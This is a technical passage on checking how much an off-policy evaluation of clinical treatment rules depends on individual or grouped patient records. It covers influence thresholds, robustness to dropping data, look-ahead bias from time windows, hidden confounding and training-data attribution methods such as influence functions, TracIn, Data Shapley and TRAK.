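The simplest safeguard is to set the rules before anyone sees the influential records. The analysts would write down the influence threshold, the question for the clinician and the consequence of each possible answer. They would also decide how many rounds of review to hold, because correcting one record changes the influence of others and can push new ones over the threshold. Without a limit, they could keep reviewing records until they liked the result. They should publish the estimate before and after the review. With only a few disputed records, they could also give the estimate for every combination of verdicts, as in the example of patients D and E.

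Setting the threshold in advance is harder. Statistical agencies usually choose a threshold by testing, on older data that staff have checked completely, how much the result would have changed if staff had checked only part of it. Researchers have no fully checked set of patient records to test this way. At five minutes each, reviewing all 6,863 transitions in the low-blood-pressure study would take about 570 hours, which is expensive but possible for a dataset that many groups use.

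Analysts could also hide from the clinician whether a record raises or lowers the estimate. This is difficult because a clinician who sees the patient's blood pressure collapse can guess the answer. Analysts could therefore ask their questions in two stages. They would first show the chart only up to the treatment and ask whether the readings and times look believable. They would then reveal what happened next and ask whether it was plausible. No study appears to have tested whether this changes clinicians' verdicts. It would not have helped in the example of the 100 transitions, where the clinician's verdicts were all correct.

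That example requires checking the records below the threshold. Ilves and Laitila propose reviewing a random sample of them and using the errors found there to estimate the errors in the rest. The analysts divide each error by the probability that its record was selected. If they review 45 of the 90 remaining transitions, each error they find counts as two. On average they will find one of the two hidden bad outcomes, which returns the estimate to −0.10. In any single review, however, they have about a one in four chance of finding neither, which leaves the estimate at −0.08, and the same chance of finding both, which moves it to −0.12.

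Ilves and Laitila measured this trade-off in a simulation in which 40% of the recorded values came from a faulty process. When errors ran in both directions and the methods used about the same number of checks, selective editing alone had a smaller typical error than the two-step method in all but one comparison. But its estimates fell almost entirely on one side of the true total, so a confidence interval around such an estimate could easily have missed the true total. A hospital deciding whether to adopt a policy may prefer a less precise estimate with a known uncertainty.

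Ilves (2025), in *Estimation with probability edited survey data under nonresponse*, points out that analysts ordinarily treat corrected values as though they had been there from the start. The intervals they calculate after any review therefore probably understate the uncertainty, because checking different records would have given a different result.

Chae, Nwankwo and colleagues (2026) apply this kind of sampling to off-policy evaluation in *Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records*. They worked with a nonprofit whose staff write notes after each meeting with a homeless client. Experts read some of the notes to code the client's progress towards housing, and a language model codes the rest cheaply but with errors. Without special training, the model put about 1% of notes in the highest category of progress, while the experts' coding implied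 4.6%. Reviewing only the most influential notes would not remove an error like this, repeated across thousands of notes.

In Chae and colleagues' design, every note has a known chance of going to an expert, and that chance is higher where the expert's answer would most reduce the uncertainty of the value estimate. Analysts can therefore concentrate on the important records and still correct for the ones they skip. For housing placement, the design needed 26% to 31% fewer expert labels than random selection to produce an interval of the same width. But the experts coded outcomes from text, which is easier to check than whether a patient's course was plausible. Chae and colleagues also did not test the method on medical records.

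## Errors spread over many records

Removing records one at a time works well when a single patient dominates the estimate. In the five-patient example, that patient was E, who survived and had a weight of 6. Suppose we replace E with twelve survivors who each have a weight of 0.5. Their combined weight is also 6, so the total weight is still 10 and the estimated survival is still 65%.

| Patient | Weight | Return | Influence | Share of the estimate | Above 5%? |
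|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | +0.034 | 5.3% | Yes |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | −0.018 | 2.8% | No |
| C | 1 | 0 | +0.072 | 11% | Yes |
| D | 2 | 0 | +0.1625 | 25% | Yes |
| Each of the twelve | 0.5 | 1 | −0.018 | 2.8% | No |

Removing all twelve lowers the estimate to 0.125, the same value as removing E did. But a clinician using the 5% threshold would review only A, C and D, who all died, and none of the survivors who produced the result.

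A patient who died exceeds the threshold with less weight than a survivor whenever the estimated survival is above 50%, because a death is then further from the average. At an estimate of 65%, a patient who died exceeds the threshold with 4.8% of the total weight, while a survivor needs 8.5%. At an estimate of 90%, a survivor needs 31%.

The new example is still stronger evidence than the old one. Its effective sample size is 11.8 rather than 2.4, and removing twelve of sixteen patients would substantially change almost any estimate. But the twelve records could share an error. They might all come from a hospital that transfers its dying patients elsewhere and records them as survivors, in which case each record would look normal despite being wrong.

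The joint influence of a set of records is the change in the estimate when analysts remove the whole set. For weighted importance sampling, the formula for one patient extends directly to a set $S$:

$$I_S=\frac{W_S}{W-W_S}\,\big(\hat v-\bar g_S\big)$$

Here $W_S$ is the set's total weight and $\bar g_S$ its weighted average return. For the twelve survivors this gives 6/4 × (0.65 − 1) = −0.525. Their individual influences add up to only −0.221. Statisticians call this masking, and it happens because each influence is calculated with the other eleven survivors still in the data, where they keep the estimate high.

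### Larger datasets

A fixed threshold also flags fewer records as a dataset grows. With equal weights and an estimated survival of 65%, no patient can exceed a 5% threshold once the dataset has 21 patients.

Copying the original five-patient table 100 times gives 500 patients. The estimate is still 65%, but each copy of E now has an influence of about 0.3%, so the review list is empty. An analyst would have to remove 70 copies of E, or 14% of the patients, to lower the estimate to 40%, the survival rate under current practice. With 5,000 patients, the number is 695, again about 14%. A larger dataset protects the estimate against a mistake in one record, but not against a mistake that affects the same proportion of records.

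Lowering the threshold as the data grow would soon give the clinician too many records to read. Analysts can instead look for the smallest set of records whose removal would reverse the conclusion.

### Searching for a small influential set

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) proposed this kind of check for economics in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*. The analyst chooses a small fraction of the data, such as 1%, and asks how much the result could change, at most, if a set of records that size were removed. Trying every set is impractical, because 400 records contain more than a billion sets of four, and checking them at one second each would take over 33 years.

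Their approximation gives every record a multiplier of 1 and calculates how fast the result changes as each multiplier begins to fall. The analyst ranks the records by this rate, takes the top 1% and adds up their rates to predict the effect of removing them. The analyst removes those records and repeats the analysis once. If the conclusion changes, it certainly depends on a small set of records, even if the prediction was rough. If the conclusion doesn't change, removing a different 1% still might change it.

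The method covers estimators that solve a smooth equation, which include weighted importance sampling with fixed weights and linear fitted Q-evaluation. For weighted importance sampling, the predicted effect of removing a set is

$$\frac{W_S}{W}\,\big(\hat v-\bar g_S\big)$$

The exact formula divides by $W-W_S$ instead of $W$, so the prediction is too small by a factor of $W/(W-W_S)$. For the twelve survivors, the predicted change is −0.21 and the true change is −0.525. The error is negligible if the removed records hold 1% of the weight. In economics, 1% of the records usually hold about that much, but in off-policy evaluation a few patients can hold most of the weight. In the sepsis evaluation by Pei and colleagues, one of 500 patients held two-thirds of the weight. For a weighted average like this one, the predicted change from removing that patient would be a third of the true change.

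Weighted importance sampling doesn't need the approximation. If the return is 1 for survival and 0 for death, removing a given number of records lowers the estimate most when those records are the survivors with the largest weights. An analyst can sort the survivors by weight and remove them one at a time, starting with the largest, until the conclusion changes.

### What the metric found

Broderick and colleagues applied their metric to several well-known economic studies, including a randomized trial of microcredit in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The estimated effect on business profit was −4.55 dollars per two weeks, with a standard error of 5.88. Removing one household changed the estimate to +0.4, and removing 15 changed it to +7.03, which was statistically significant. The sign change from removing one household is the less surprising result, because the original estimate was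 smaller than its standard error and so did not establish the direction of the effect.

In the Oregon Medicaid experiment, the state used a lottery to offer health insurance to low-income adults. The original analysis found improvements in all seven measures of health, most with p-values well below 0.01. Even so, removing about 0.5% of the roughly 22,000 people reversed the direction of the effect for most of the measures. One measure, the number of days when poor health did not interfere with usual activities, lost statistical significance when about ten people were removed.

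Other results held up even after 5% or 10% of the data was removed. Trimming outliers beforehand did not guarantee that a result would hold up. In a study of cash transfers, the original researchers had trimmed extreme values for the better-off households, yet the results for those households were much more sensitive to removing data than the results for poor households.

Sensitivity of this kind doesn't require bad data or a wrong model. Broderick and colleagues show that, by their approximation, removing a fraction $\alpha$ of the records can reverse a result when

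$$\frac{\Delta}{\hat\sigma}\le \hat{\mathcal T}_\alpha$$

The signal $\Delta$ is how far the estimate must move to change the conclusion. The noise $\hat\sigma$ is the standard error multiplied by $\sqrt N$, so it does not shrink as the dataset grows. The shape $\hat{\mathcal T}_\alpha$ depends on how influence is distributed. It is 0.0266 when the distribution is normal and the fraction $\alpha$ is 1%.

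A result is statistically significant at the usual level when $\Delta/\hat\sigma$ exceeds $1.96/\sqrt N$. This threshold falls as the number of records grows. With normally distributed influences, the threshold below which a result can reverse when the worst 1% of records are missing stays at 0.0266. The two thresholds are equal at about 5,400 records, so in a larger dataset a result can be significant and still reverse when those records are missing. A narrow confidence interval around a value estimate therefore doesn't rule out dependence on a small group of patients.

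Broderick and colleagues suggest treating such results as less likely to hold in a slightly different population, rather than discarding them. For a treatment rule, that population could come from a hospital with a different mix of patients.

*Robustness of OLS to sample removals* (2025) proves that ordinary least squares, the standard way of fitting a straight line, is robust under mild conditions when the number of removed records is very small compared with the total. This is compatible with the economic examples because the proof concerns a removed share that becomes negligible, whereas the metric holds the share fixed at, say, 1%. An analyst with real data can find out how small is small enough only by checking.

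### When the search misses the set

The shortcut can miss the sets it is meant to find. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) identifies the main weakness as the assumption that a set's influence is the sum of its members' influences. In *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) tested how much this assumption matters for least squares. They compared methods that add up individual influences with a greedy method, which repeatedly removes the most influential record, refits the line and recalculates every influence.

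In one simulation, 1,000 points follow a downward slope, and ten more lie far to the right and higher up. These ten make the fitted line slope upward. Removing one of them barely changes the slope, because the other nine still tilt the line upward. The additive methods therefore remove a mixture of the ten and ordinary points, which doesn't reverse the slope. The greedy method finds all ten.

They found the same problem in real data. In each case below, a set smaller than 1% of the records reverses the slope.

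| Data | Records | Set removed | Slope before and after | Additive methods | Greedy method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity of two genes in mouse brain cells | 65,539 | 172 | 0.536 to −0.003 | Missed it | Found it |
| House prices and pool area (thinned sample) | 340 | 3 | 207.78 to −6.66 | Missed it | Found it |
| Sparrow measurements (thinned sample) | About 130 | 1 | −0.69 to 0.399 | Found it | Found it |

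The sparrow record in the last row could describe another species, contain a typing mistake or be correct. Statistics can single out the record but can't determine which of these is true, so someone who knows sparrows has to check it.

Huang and colleagues recommend using the greedy method together with plots of the data. On 75,000 simulated records with 50 variables, the greedy method took about 76 seconds, while the approximation by Broderick and colleagues took 0.03 seconds. Huang and colleagues found no realistic case where the greedy method with exact recalculation failed, although they and others could construct artificial cases where it did.

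That result may not carry over to fitted Q-evaluation with neighbours. If only two recorded patients received the policy's treatment in some state and their outcomes were the same, each has an influence of zero. The greedy method therefore gives neither priority for removal, even if removing both would change the estimate. An analyst can catch this case by also removing whole neighbourhoods, since the evaluation already identifies the records in each one.

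Newer algorithms make larger searches possible. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) reports a method that handles millions of observations on a single processor thread, with most of the time spent fitting the original model. It also warns that someone could use such a method to get a preferred answer by choosing which records to leave out. A developer who deletes records after an influence analysis should therefore publish the list of deletions.

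A clinician may struggle to judge a set of 70 patients who have nothing obvious in common. *Stress-Testing Causal Claims via Cardinality Repairs* (2025) presents a method that searches for individual records whose removal would change an estimated effect, and also for compact groups defined by a few characteristics, which are easier to judge. In a treatment evaluation, such a group might be patients over 80 from one hospital. A clinician could say whether that hospital treats or records these patients differently, and the analysts could investigate its data. The method only finds groups that the recorded variables can describe.

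### The fragility index

Clinicians may already know a related measure from randomized trials, the fragility index, which is the number of patients whose outcomes would have to change for a trial's result to lose statistical significance. Analysts usually calculate it by recoding survivors as deaths, one at a time, in the group with fewer deaths.

In a hypothetical trial with 20 patients in each group, one patient dies on a new drug and eight die on placebo. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small tables, gives a p-value of 0.020. One more death on the drug would raise the p-value to 0.065, so the fragility index is 1.

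Removing any two patients from the same trial leaves the result significant, but removing three who died on placebo raises the p-value to 0.075, above the 0.05 threshold. Changing a patient's outcome has a larger effect than removing the patient because it takes away a survivor and adds a death.

The fragility index suits a trial because every patient in a group counts equally. Importance sampling weights patients unequally, so analysts would also have to say whose outcomes they changed. In the original five-patient table, changing only E's outcome lowers the estimate from 0.65 to 0.05. In the version with twelve survivors, analysts would have to change five outcomes or remove nine patients to bring the estimate to 0.40.

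The index also depends on a significance cut-off. A very large trial whose p-value is just under 0.05 can have an index of 1, although changing one outcome hardly alters its estimated benefit. For a value estimate, the number of changes needed to eliminate the advantage over current practice is more informative. Neither count measures how likely the errors are. An index of 1 is worrying if ten patients dropped out and their outcomes are unknown, but less so if the investigators confirmed every death.

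### Treatments paired with the wrong state

All these methods look for a minority of records that could mislead. If an error affects every record, removing some of them leaves the error in the rest.

Sepsis studies often summarize patient data over 4-hour windows, which leaves them open to an error of this kind. Of the 13 earlier studies that Sun and Tang list, ten used only 4-hour windows. If a researcher summarizes the state and the treatment over the same window, the state can include measurements taken after the treatment began. Frost and colleagues cite research showing that this carries a significant risk of look-ahead bias, in which the model learns from information nobody had when the clinician chose the treatment.

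Suppose a patient's mean arterial pressure is 56 at 8:30. The clinician gives fluid at 9:00, and by 11:00 the pressure is 72. A researcher who summarizes the window from 8:00 to 12:00 records an average pressure of 64 and a dose of fluid. The data appear to show that the clinician gave fluid when the pressure was 64, but the clinician was responding to a pressure of 56.

The summary also includes part of the treatment's effect. Patients who respond well have higher average pressures in that window, and they tend to do well afterward. A model trained on this data can learn that fluid works well at a pressure of 64, although these patients reached that average partly because the fluid had already raised their pressure. When a new, untreated patient has a pressure of 64, the model may recommend fluid based on patients who were in a different condition when they received it.

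The remedy is to pair the state from each window with the treatment from the next, as Sun and Tang do when constructing their data. A model then bases its recommendation only on information that would have been available before the treatment.

Influence analysis would probably not reveal the original error. If a researcher has paired hundreds of patients with the wrong state in the same way, those patients' records are neighbours of one another, so each has little influence. Each record also looks reasonable, since a clinician might well give fluid at a pressure of 64. Deleting records cannot restore the correct order, so the researcher has to rebuild the dataset from the original times.

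### Does off-policy evaluation detect the harm?

Shifting the pairing creates a different problem when the windows are wide. In the example, the fluid given at 9:00 is now paired with the state from 4:00 to 8:00, when the pressure might have been 75. The reading of 56 falls in the following window, so the data appear to show a stable patient whose pressure dropped after receiving fluid.

Frost and colleagues found this reversal in insulin records, and it became more common as the windows widened. Averaging also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low glucose and merged separate insulin decisions into one. Of the 50 healthcare studies they reviewed, 43 had resampled time.

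To measure the consequences, the researchers used a diabetes simulator with 30 virtual patients. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts the simulator as a substitute for animal studies before human trials. The researchers changed it so that the time between decisions varied, then trained a computer agent to act as a competent clinician and generate the records. They trained three algorithms on different versions of those records. One imitated the simulated clinician, and the other two were designed to improve on it. The researchers then tested the resulting policies on the virtual patients. The table compares the policies' actual results with the predictions of fitted Q-evaluation.

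| Records used | Actual performance | Prediction by fitted Q-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Original times | The two improving algorithms clearly outperformed the simulated clinician | Reasonably accurate |
| A decision every 10 minutes, filled in by interpolation | At most a modest improvement, from one algorithm | Reasonably accurate |
| 2-hour windows | No improvement | Far too optimistic |
| 4-hour windows | Worse than the simulated clinician with all three algorithms | Far too optimistic |

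Policies trained on 4-hour windows performed up to 60% worse than those trained on the original times. Evaluation on resampled records still predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as good as those the policies achieved. Training and evaluation used the same distorted records, so treatments that only appeared to work in those records looked good in both. Frost and colleagues conclude that standard retrospective evaluation cannot detect the problem when it uses similarly resampled data.

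The size of the effect may differ in real hospitals. The simulator's decision times were random, whereas clinicians check more often on patients who are getting worse, and real records contain many more measurements than the simulated ones. But the researchers could run each policy in the simulator and see the true result, which is impossible in a study of past records.

Shorter windows reduce the distortion, but evidence from real patients is less clear. Sun and Tang compared windows of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours on the same sepsis patients. With one training method, policies using 1-hour and 2-hour windows gave the best and most stable results overall, but another method produced a different pattern. The comparison had to rely on weighted importance sampling, whose estimates vary more when shorter windows divide a patient's record into more steps. Sun and Tang capped the weights to make the comparison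 fairer.

### Hidden confounding can leave every record plausible

Someone with the original records can at least see errors in timing, but hidden confounding can bias an evaluation even when every entry is correct.

Suppose 200 patients have the same recorded blood pressure. Half also have the cold, mottled skin described earlier, which is missing from the data. Clinicians usually start a vasopressor in those patients. Suppose also that the drug does not affect survival.

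| | Given the drug | Deaths | Not given the drug | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mottled skin | 80 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Normal skin | 20 | 2 | 80 | 8 |
| All patients in the data | 100 | 42 | 100 | 18 |

A rule that never gives the drug has an estimated survival of 82%, because the data do not distinguish the two kinds of patient and every untreated patient therefore has the same weight. Actual survival is 70% and would still be 70% under the rule, so the rule would not save the 12 extra patients in every 100 that the estimate implies.

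The estimate passes every check described so far. Its effective sample size is 100. The most influential patients are those who died without the drug, and removing any one of them changes the estimate by only 1%. An analyst would have to remove 40 of the 82 untreated survivors to lower the estimate to 70%. A clinician who read all 200 records would find no mistake, because some patients with low pressure do recover without a vasopressor, and some who receive one die. The problem is in the comparison between treated and untreated patients, which no single record contains.

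More patients would not help, since 200,000 in the same proportions would also give 82%. *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Lee, Zou and Kosorok, 2026) explains why, using the case of a single decision based on a detailed history, of which the evaluator sees only a reduced version. The evaluator can determine a policy's value only if, for each treatment, all histories that look the same in the reduced data have the same weight. Otherwise, different true values could produce the same data.

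In the example, the correct weight for an untreated patient is 1 / 0.2 = 5 with mottled skin and 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 without it. These weights would give the correct estimate, 70%. But the data don't show which untreated patients had mottled skin.

If 9 of the 10 deaths among untreated patients with mottled skin had instead occurred among those with normal skin, the data would look the same, but survival under the rule would be 87%. Even an analyst who knew how often clinicians treat each kind of patient could only narrow survival under the rule to between 55% and 89%.

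Gottesman and colleagues hope that checking influential records will increase confidence that an estimate doesn't depend on confounded observations. Checking can do this for an isolated case, such as a patient who went untreated after a family's decision, but not when the same unrecorded sign affects treatment throughout the data. In that situation, clinicians can help more by explaining how they decide than by judging records. If an analyst asked why they would start a vasopressor in only one of two patients with the same blood pressure, they might immediately mention the patient's skin.

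### What one odd record can reveal

An error that affects every record may be obvious in only a few, and a clinician who notices it there can alert the analysts to the rest. Noticing the mistimed treatment in the low-blood-pressure data, for example, could have led analysts to check all the treatment times. Ji and colleagues looked at individual patients in this way and traced implausible discharges to how the original study had cut long stays short.

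A clinician's chance of noticing the error depends on how often it is visible and how many records the clinician reads. If it is visible in one record in ten, a clinician who reads six randomly chosen records has a 47% chance of seeing at least one example. With 30 records, the chance is 96%. Influential records are not a random sample, so their chance could be higher or lower. Adding some randomly chosen records would make the review depend less on whether the influential ones happen to show the error.

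The clinician also needs to see the original times. On a chart that shows only 4-hour averages, fluid given at a pressure of 64 looks normal. The individual readings show that the pressure was 56 before the fluid and 72 afterward.

Analysts then have to count how often the same problem occurs in other records. Frost and colleagues measured the reversed glucose readings by checking every pair in their data, which no clinician could do by hand. For hidden confounding, a note about mottled skin in one patient's chart could lead analysts to search other patients' notes for it and add it to the state. They can't do this if nobody recorded the mottled skin.

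## Other methods of tracing a result to its training data

The exact formulas for a record's influence on a value estimate do not cover neural networks. Researchers working on other kinds of prediction have faced the same problem and developed general data attribution methods, which score each training record by its contribution to a model's output. Different methods measure contribution differently, and many of the scores poorly predict how the output would change if the network were retrained without the record.

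### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a statistical technique from the 1970s to modern machine learning. An influence function measures how fast a result changes as the weight of one training record begins to change. Let $\theta$ be the trained parameters, $L(z,\theta)$ the model's error on record $z$ (its loss), and $f$ the result of interest. The predicted effect of removing $z$ from $n$ records is

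$$f_{-z}-f\;\approx\;\frac1n\,\nabla f(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

The gradient $\nabla L(z,\theta)$ describes how the loss on record $z$ changes with the parameters. The Hessian $H$, a matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, measures how sharply that loss curves across the data as a whole. Record $z$ shifts the parameters less in directions where the curve is sharper. Multiplying by $\nabla f$ converts the change in parameters into a change in the result.

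Like the approximation by Broderick and colleagues, the formula extrapolates from a tiny change in weight, so it understates the effect of removing a record that supplies much of the evidence. In linear regression, it leaves out the exact formula's division by $1-h$, and this omission matters most for isolated records.

The formula assumes that training has reached the point of lowest loss, but developers of neural networks usually stop earlier, and the Hessian may then have no usable inverse. Analysts therefore add a constant to the Hessian, which changes the quantity they are calculating. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) describes the new quantity as how the model would change if someone increased its loss on the record while keeping its parameters and other predictions close to their current values. The paper names two large sources of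 error: training stops early, and the formula treats retraining as if it started from the finished parameters instead of from scratch.

### Gradient tracing

TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced, avoids the Hessian by following the training process itself. A network learns in small steps, each of which changes the parameters to reduce the loss on a few records. If a step on record $z$ also reduces the loss on a test case $z'$, then $z$ gets credit for the improvement. The practical version adds up this credit at $k$ checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training:

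$$\text{TracIn}(z,z')=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla L(z,\theta_i)\cdot\nabla L(z',\theta_i)$$

Here $\eta_i$ is the step size. The product of the gradients is positive when a step that improves the prediction for $z$ also improves it for $z'$.

The scores depend on which checkpoints are used, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that using only a few may make the scores less accurate. In one of Garima and colleagues' tests, an early checkpoint mostly revealed mislabelled deer and frogs, while a later one revealed mislabelled trucks. The scores also don't account for how later training steps affect an earlier change, which they may undo.

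Outliers are another problem. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) cites earlier work showing that some outliers have very large gradients, which exaggerates their influence. The same property probably helps TracIn find errors. Garima and colleagues gave 10% of a set of everyday photographs wrong labels, then ranked each photograph by its influence on its own loss. More than 80% of the wrong labels were in the top 20% of TracIn's ranking, compared with less than 50% for two other methods. All three methods used only the network's last layer, so the test does not show how the full versions compare. This kind of ranking can help a reviewer find odd records, but it does not measure how much a value estimate depends on them.

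### Data Shapley and the problem of identical records

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, use an idea from game theory to divide credit among records. Let $V(S)$ be the performance of a model trained on a set of records $S$. The Data Shapley value of record $i$ in a dataset $D$ of $n$ records is

$$\phi_i=\frac1n\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

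This is the average improvement from adding record $i$ to datasets of every size. It can also be calculated by adding the records one at a time, crediting each with the improvement it produces, and averaging over all possible orders.

Ghorbani and Zou justify the formula by three conditions. A record that never changes performance must have a value of zero, two records that always contribute equally must have the same value, and when performance is the sum of separate scores, a record's value must be the sum of its values for each score. This is the only formula that meets all three conditions, up to a constant multiplier.

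Suppose two hospitals supply identical records, and either one is enough for a result worth 1. Without both, the result is worth 0. If an analyst removes one record, the other still supports the result, so each has an influence of zero. The Shapley calculation considers adding a record to an empty dataset, where it contributes 1, and adding it to a dataset that already has the copy, where it contributes 0:

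$$\phi_1=\phi_2=\tfrac12\,(1+0)=\tfrac12$$

Someone paying the hospitals for data would want the Shapley values, because both hospitals supplied useful data and payment based on the effect of removal would give them nothing. A clinician looking for an error that could overturn the result needs the influence score, which is zero here. Even if one record is wrong, discarding it doesn't change the result, so the clinician should look elsewhere first.

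The zeros are misleading if both records contain the same error, which is likely if someone copied one from the other. Removing the pair would lower the result by 1, and the clinician needs that figure. A Shapley value of one half would draw attention to each record, but it would not show that both have to be wrong for the result to be affected, because a single record that adds 0.5 to the result in every possible dataset has the same value.

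*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) explains that the checkpoint version of TracIn gives identical records the same score, while the original version almost always gives them different scores because training uses them at different times.

The computation needed for exact Data Shapley values grows exponentially with the number of records. The 346 patients in the low-blood-pressure evaluation could form about $10^{104}$ different sets. Ghorbani and Zou therefore add records in randomly sampled orders, stopping each pass once performance is close to that of the full dataset. This takes little computation for importance sampling, where adding a patient only updates two sums, but a neural network has to be retrained repeatedly.

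A record's value also depends on which other records are in the dataset. *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (2020) proposes averaging that value over many datasets drawn from the same population to make it more stable.

The meaning of $V$ is a more serious problem for treatment evaluation. Ghorbani and Zou measure predictive accuracy, so a record with a negative value makes the model less accurate, and deleting it can be sensible. A value estimate does not measure accuracy. In the five-patient example, patients A, C and D died, so including them can only lower the estimated survival. If analysts used the estimate as $V$ and deleted every record with a negative value, only survivors would remain and the estimate would be 100%. The appropriate $V$ would be the accuracy of the estimate, which nobody can measure without treating patients under the new rule.

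### Datamodels and TRAK

Datamodels, introduced in 2022, measure the effect of records by experiment. Researchers train a network on each of many random subsets of the data and record the result $f(S_j)$ each time. They then fit a linear model that predicts the result from a list $\mathbf 1_{S_j}$ showing which records were included:

$$\min_{\beta}\;\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(\beta^\top\mathbf 1_{S_j}-f(S_j)\big)^2+\lambda\lVert\beta\rVert_1$$

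The coefficient $\beta_i$ is the score of record $i$, and the last term pushes the scores of unimportant records to zero. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, found that these scores predicted the results of retraining well, but that computing them could require training tens or hundreds of thousands of networks.

The identical records show how datamodels relate to the other methods. Suppose each random subset includes each copy independently with probability $\alpha$. A copy matters only when the other is absent, so its score is $1-\alpha$, ignoring the last term. The score is 0.5 when the subsets include half the data and 0.1 when they include 90%. It falls to zero as the subsets approach the full dataset, which matches the result from removal. Averaging $1-\alpha$ over every possible fraction gives 0.5, the Shapley value. The three methods give the copies different scores because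 they measure a copy's effect with different amounts of the other data present.

When a claim is based on one fixed set of patients, the relevant comparison is usually between results with the full dataset and results after removing records from it. Datamodels with a smaller $\alpha$ would suit a hospital that wants to know whether the claim would still hold without a large part of the data.

TRAK is a faster approximation. Park and colleagues treat the network as a linear model whose features are the network's gradients. They compress those gradients, then apply an old formula that estimates how a logistic regression would change if a record were removed. They average the scores from several networks. In two of their tests, on images and on text, TRAK was as accurate as datamodels and 100 to 1,000 times faster. Its accuracy depends on how closely the linear model matches the network.

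### Why similar patients may not be influential

The simplest alternative is to retrieve the past patients who most resemble the current patient. This needs only a measure of similarity, and the output is easy to understand. But how closely a past patient resembles the current one can be unrelated to how much that patient's record influenced the model's estimate.

In the earlier two-step example, transitions 1 and 2 start with low pressure, and transitions 3 and 4 start in the improved state that follows. For a new patient with low pressure, retrieval would find transitions 1 and 2, although removing either one leaves the starting value unchanged. It would miss transition 4, whose removal lowers that value from 0.5 to 0.

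Koh and Liang found a similar mismatch with images. When a network correctly classified a picture of a fish, some of the training images that helped most were of dogs. With handwritten digits, some training images of a 7 made the model less likely to recognize another 7. A search for similar images with the same label would have treated those 7s as supporting evidence.

Influential records can also be hard to interpret. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained language models with and without sentences containing a particular fact or grammatical construction, so they could check that the models had learned it from those sentences. They then tested whether three influence methods would find those sentences. The highest-scoring sentences were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the fact or construction, and the proportion that did varied with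 the setting. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite work in which keyword search was better than an influence method at finding text that stated a fact.

A clinician may therefore read an influential patient's record and see no reason for its influence. Showing similar patients alongside it can help the clinician see whether the calculation is grouping patients who belong together. With neighbour-based fitted Q-evaluation, the patients shown should be the neighbours the calculation used, since another measure of similarity could select different patients.

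The table compares the methods when an analyst wants to score every record for a single result.

| Method | Question | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Removal and retraining | What would the result be without this record? | One training run per record |
| Influence function | How fast does the result change with the record's weight? | One gradient per record, plus an approximation of the Hessian's effect |
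| TracIn | How much did training on this record improve the result? | One gradient per record at each checkpoint |
| Data Shapley | What is the record's share of the credit? | Up to one training run per record for each random order |
| Datamodels | How much does including the record help when other data are missing? | Often tens of thousands of training runs |
| TRAK | The same as datamodels, approximately | A few training runs, and one gradient per record for each |
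| Similarity retrieval | Which records resemble this patient? | One comparison per record |

### How well the scores match retraining

In an early test, Koh and Liang examined the 100 most influential images for a small network with 2,616 parameters and found a correlation of 0.86 between the predicted and actual changes. However, they started each retraining run from the finished parameters, so the test shared one of the formula's assumptions. In 2023, Park and colleagues found that influence functions and simpler measures of similarity poorly predicted the effects of retraining in larger networks.

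*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the influence function by working backward through every step of training, so it does not need to assume that training reached the lowest loss. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets containing 1% of the training images and retrained an image classifier. The method's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual results, compared with 0.25 for the older methods. For a language model with two billion parameters, the correlation was 0.97, while the older methods did no better than guessing.

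These tests kept the random starting parameters and the order of the data the same in every run. Training on identical data often produces a different network each time, and that variation can hide the effect of one record. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) tested removing single records, with independent random settings, in a small network that predicted the strength of concrete. The correlation between predicted and actual results was close to zero and became high only after averaging over a very large number of runs.

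*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains more of the older methods' errors. It examines methods that follow the training steps. These methods assumed plain gradient descent, but most developers now use AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each parameter and carries over part of earlier steps. Accounting for AdamW improved the correlations in all four settings tested. Accuracy still depended heavily on the learning rate, which controls how large the steps are. In one image network, the correlation was 0.79 at the lowest learning rate and 0.09 at the highest.

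Tracing a result to its training data is even harder in reinforcement learning. *RL-IF* tested its own method and TracIn on two simulated robots, whose control policies collected new data after each round of training.

| Test | Removal | Older method | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and Engstrom, image classifier | Random 1% of records | 0.25 | 0.96 |
| Deng and colleagues, four networks | One record from one training step | 0.02 to 0.72 | 0.09 to 0.84 |
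| *RL-IF*, two simulated robots | Subsets of the agent's experience | 0.06 and 0.14 | 0.19 and 0.22 |

The rows are not directly comparable because the tests removed different things and controlled randomness differently. Even so, an analyst cannot assume that a method with a correlation of 0.96 for an image classifier would do as well on a treatment evaluation.

### Fitted Q-evaluation with a neural network

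In fitted Q-evaluation, a record can affect a patient's starting value through both the final regression and the targets from earlier rounds. Methods designed for ordinary prediction can miss the effect through those targets.

Suppose the model in the two-step example stores a separate value for each state. The gradient for transition 4 involves only the improved state's value, and the gradient for the starting value involves only the low-pressure state's. Their dot product is zero, so TracIn gives transition 4 a score of zero. An influence function for the last round of regression also gives zero, because it treats the targets as fixed, but the true influence is −0.5. A neural network shares parameters between states, so its scores would rarely be exactly zero, but they would still leave out the effect a transition has by changing the targets.

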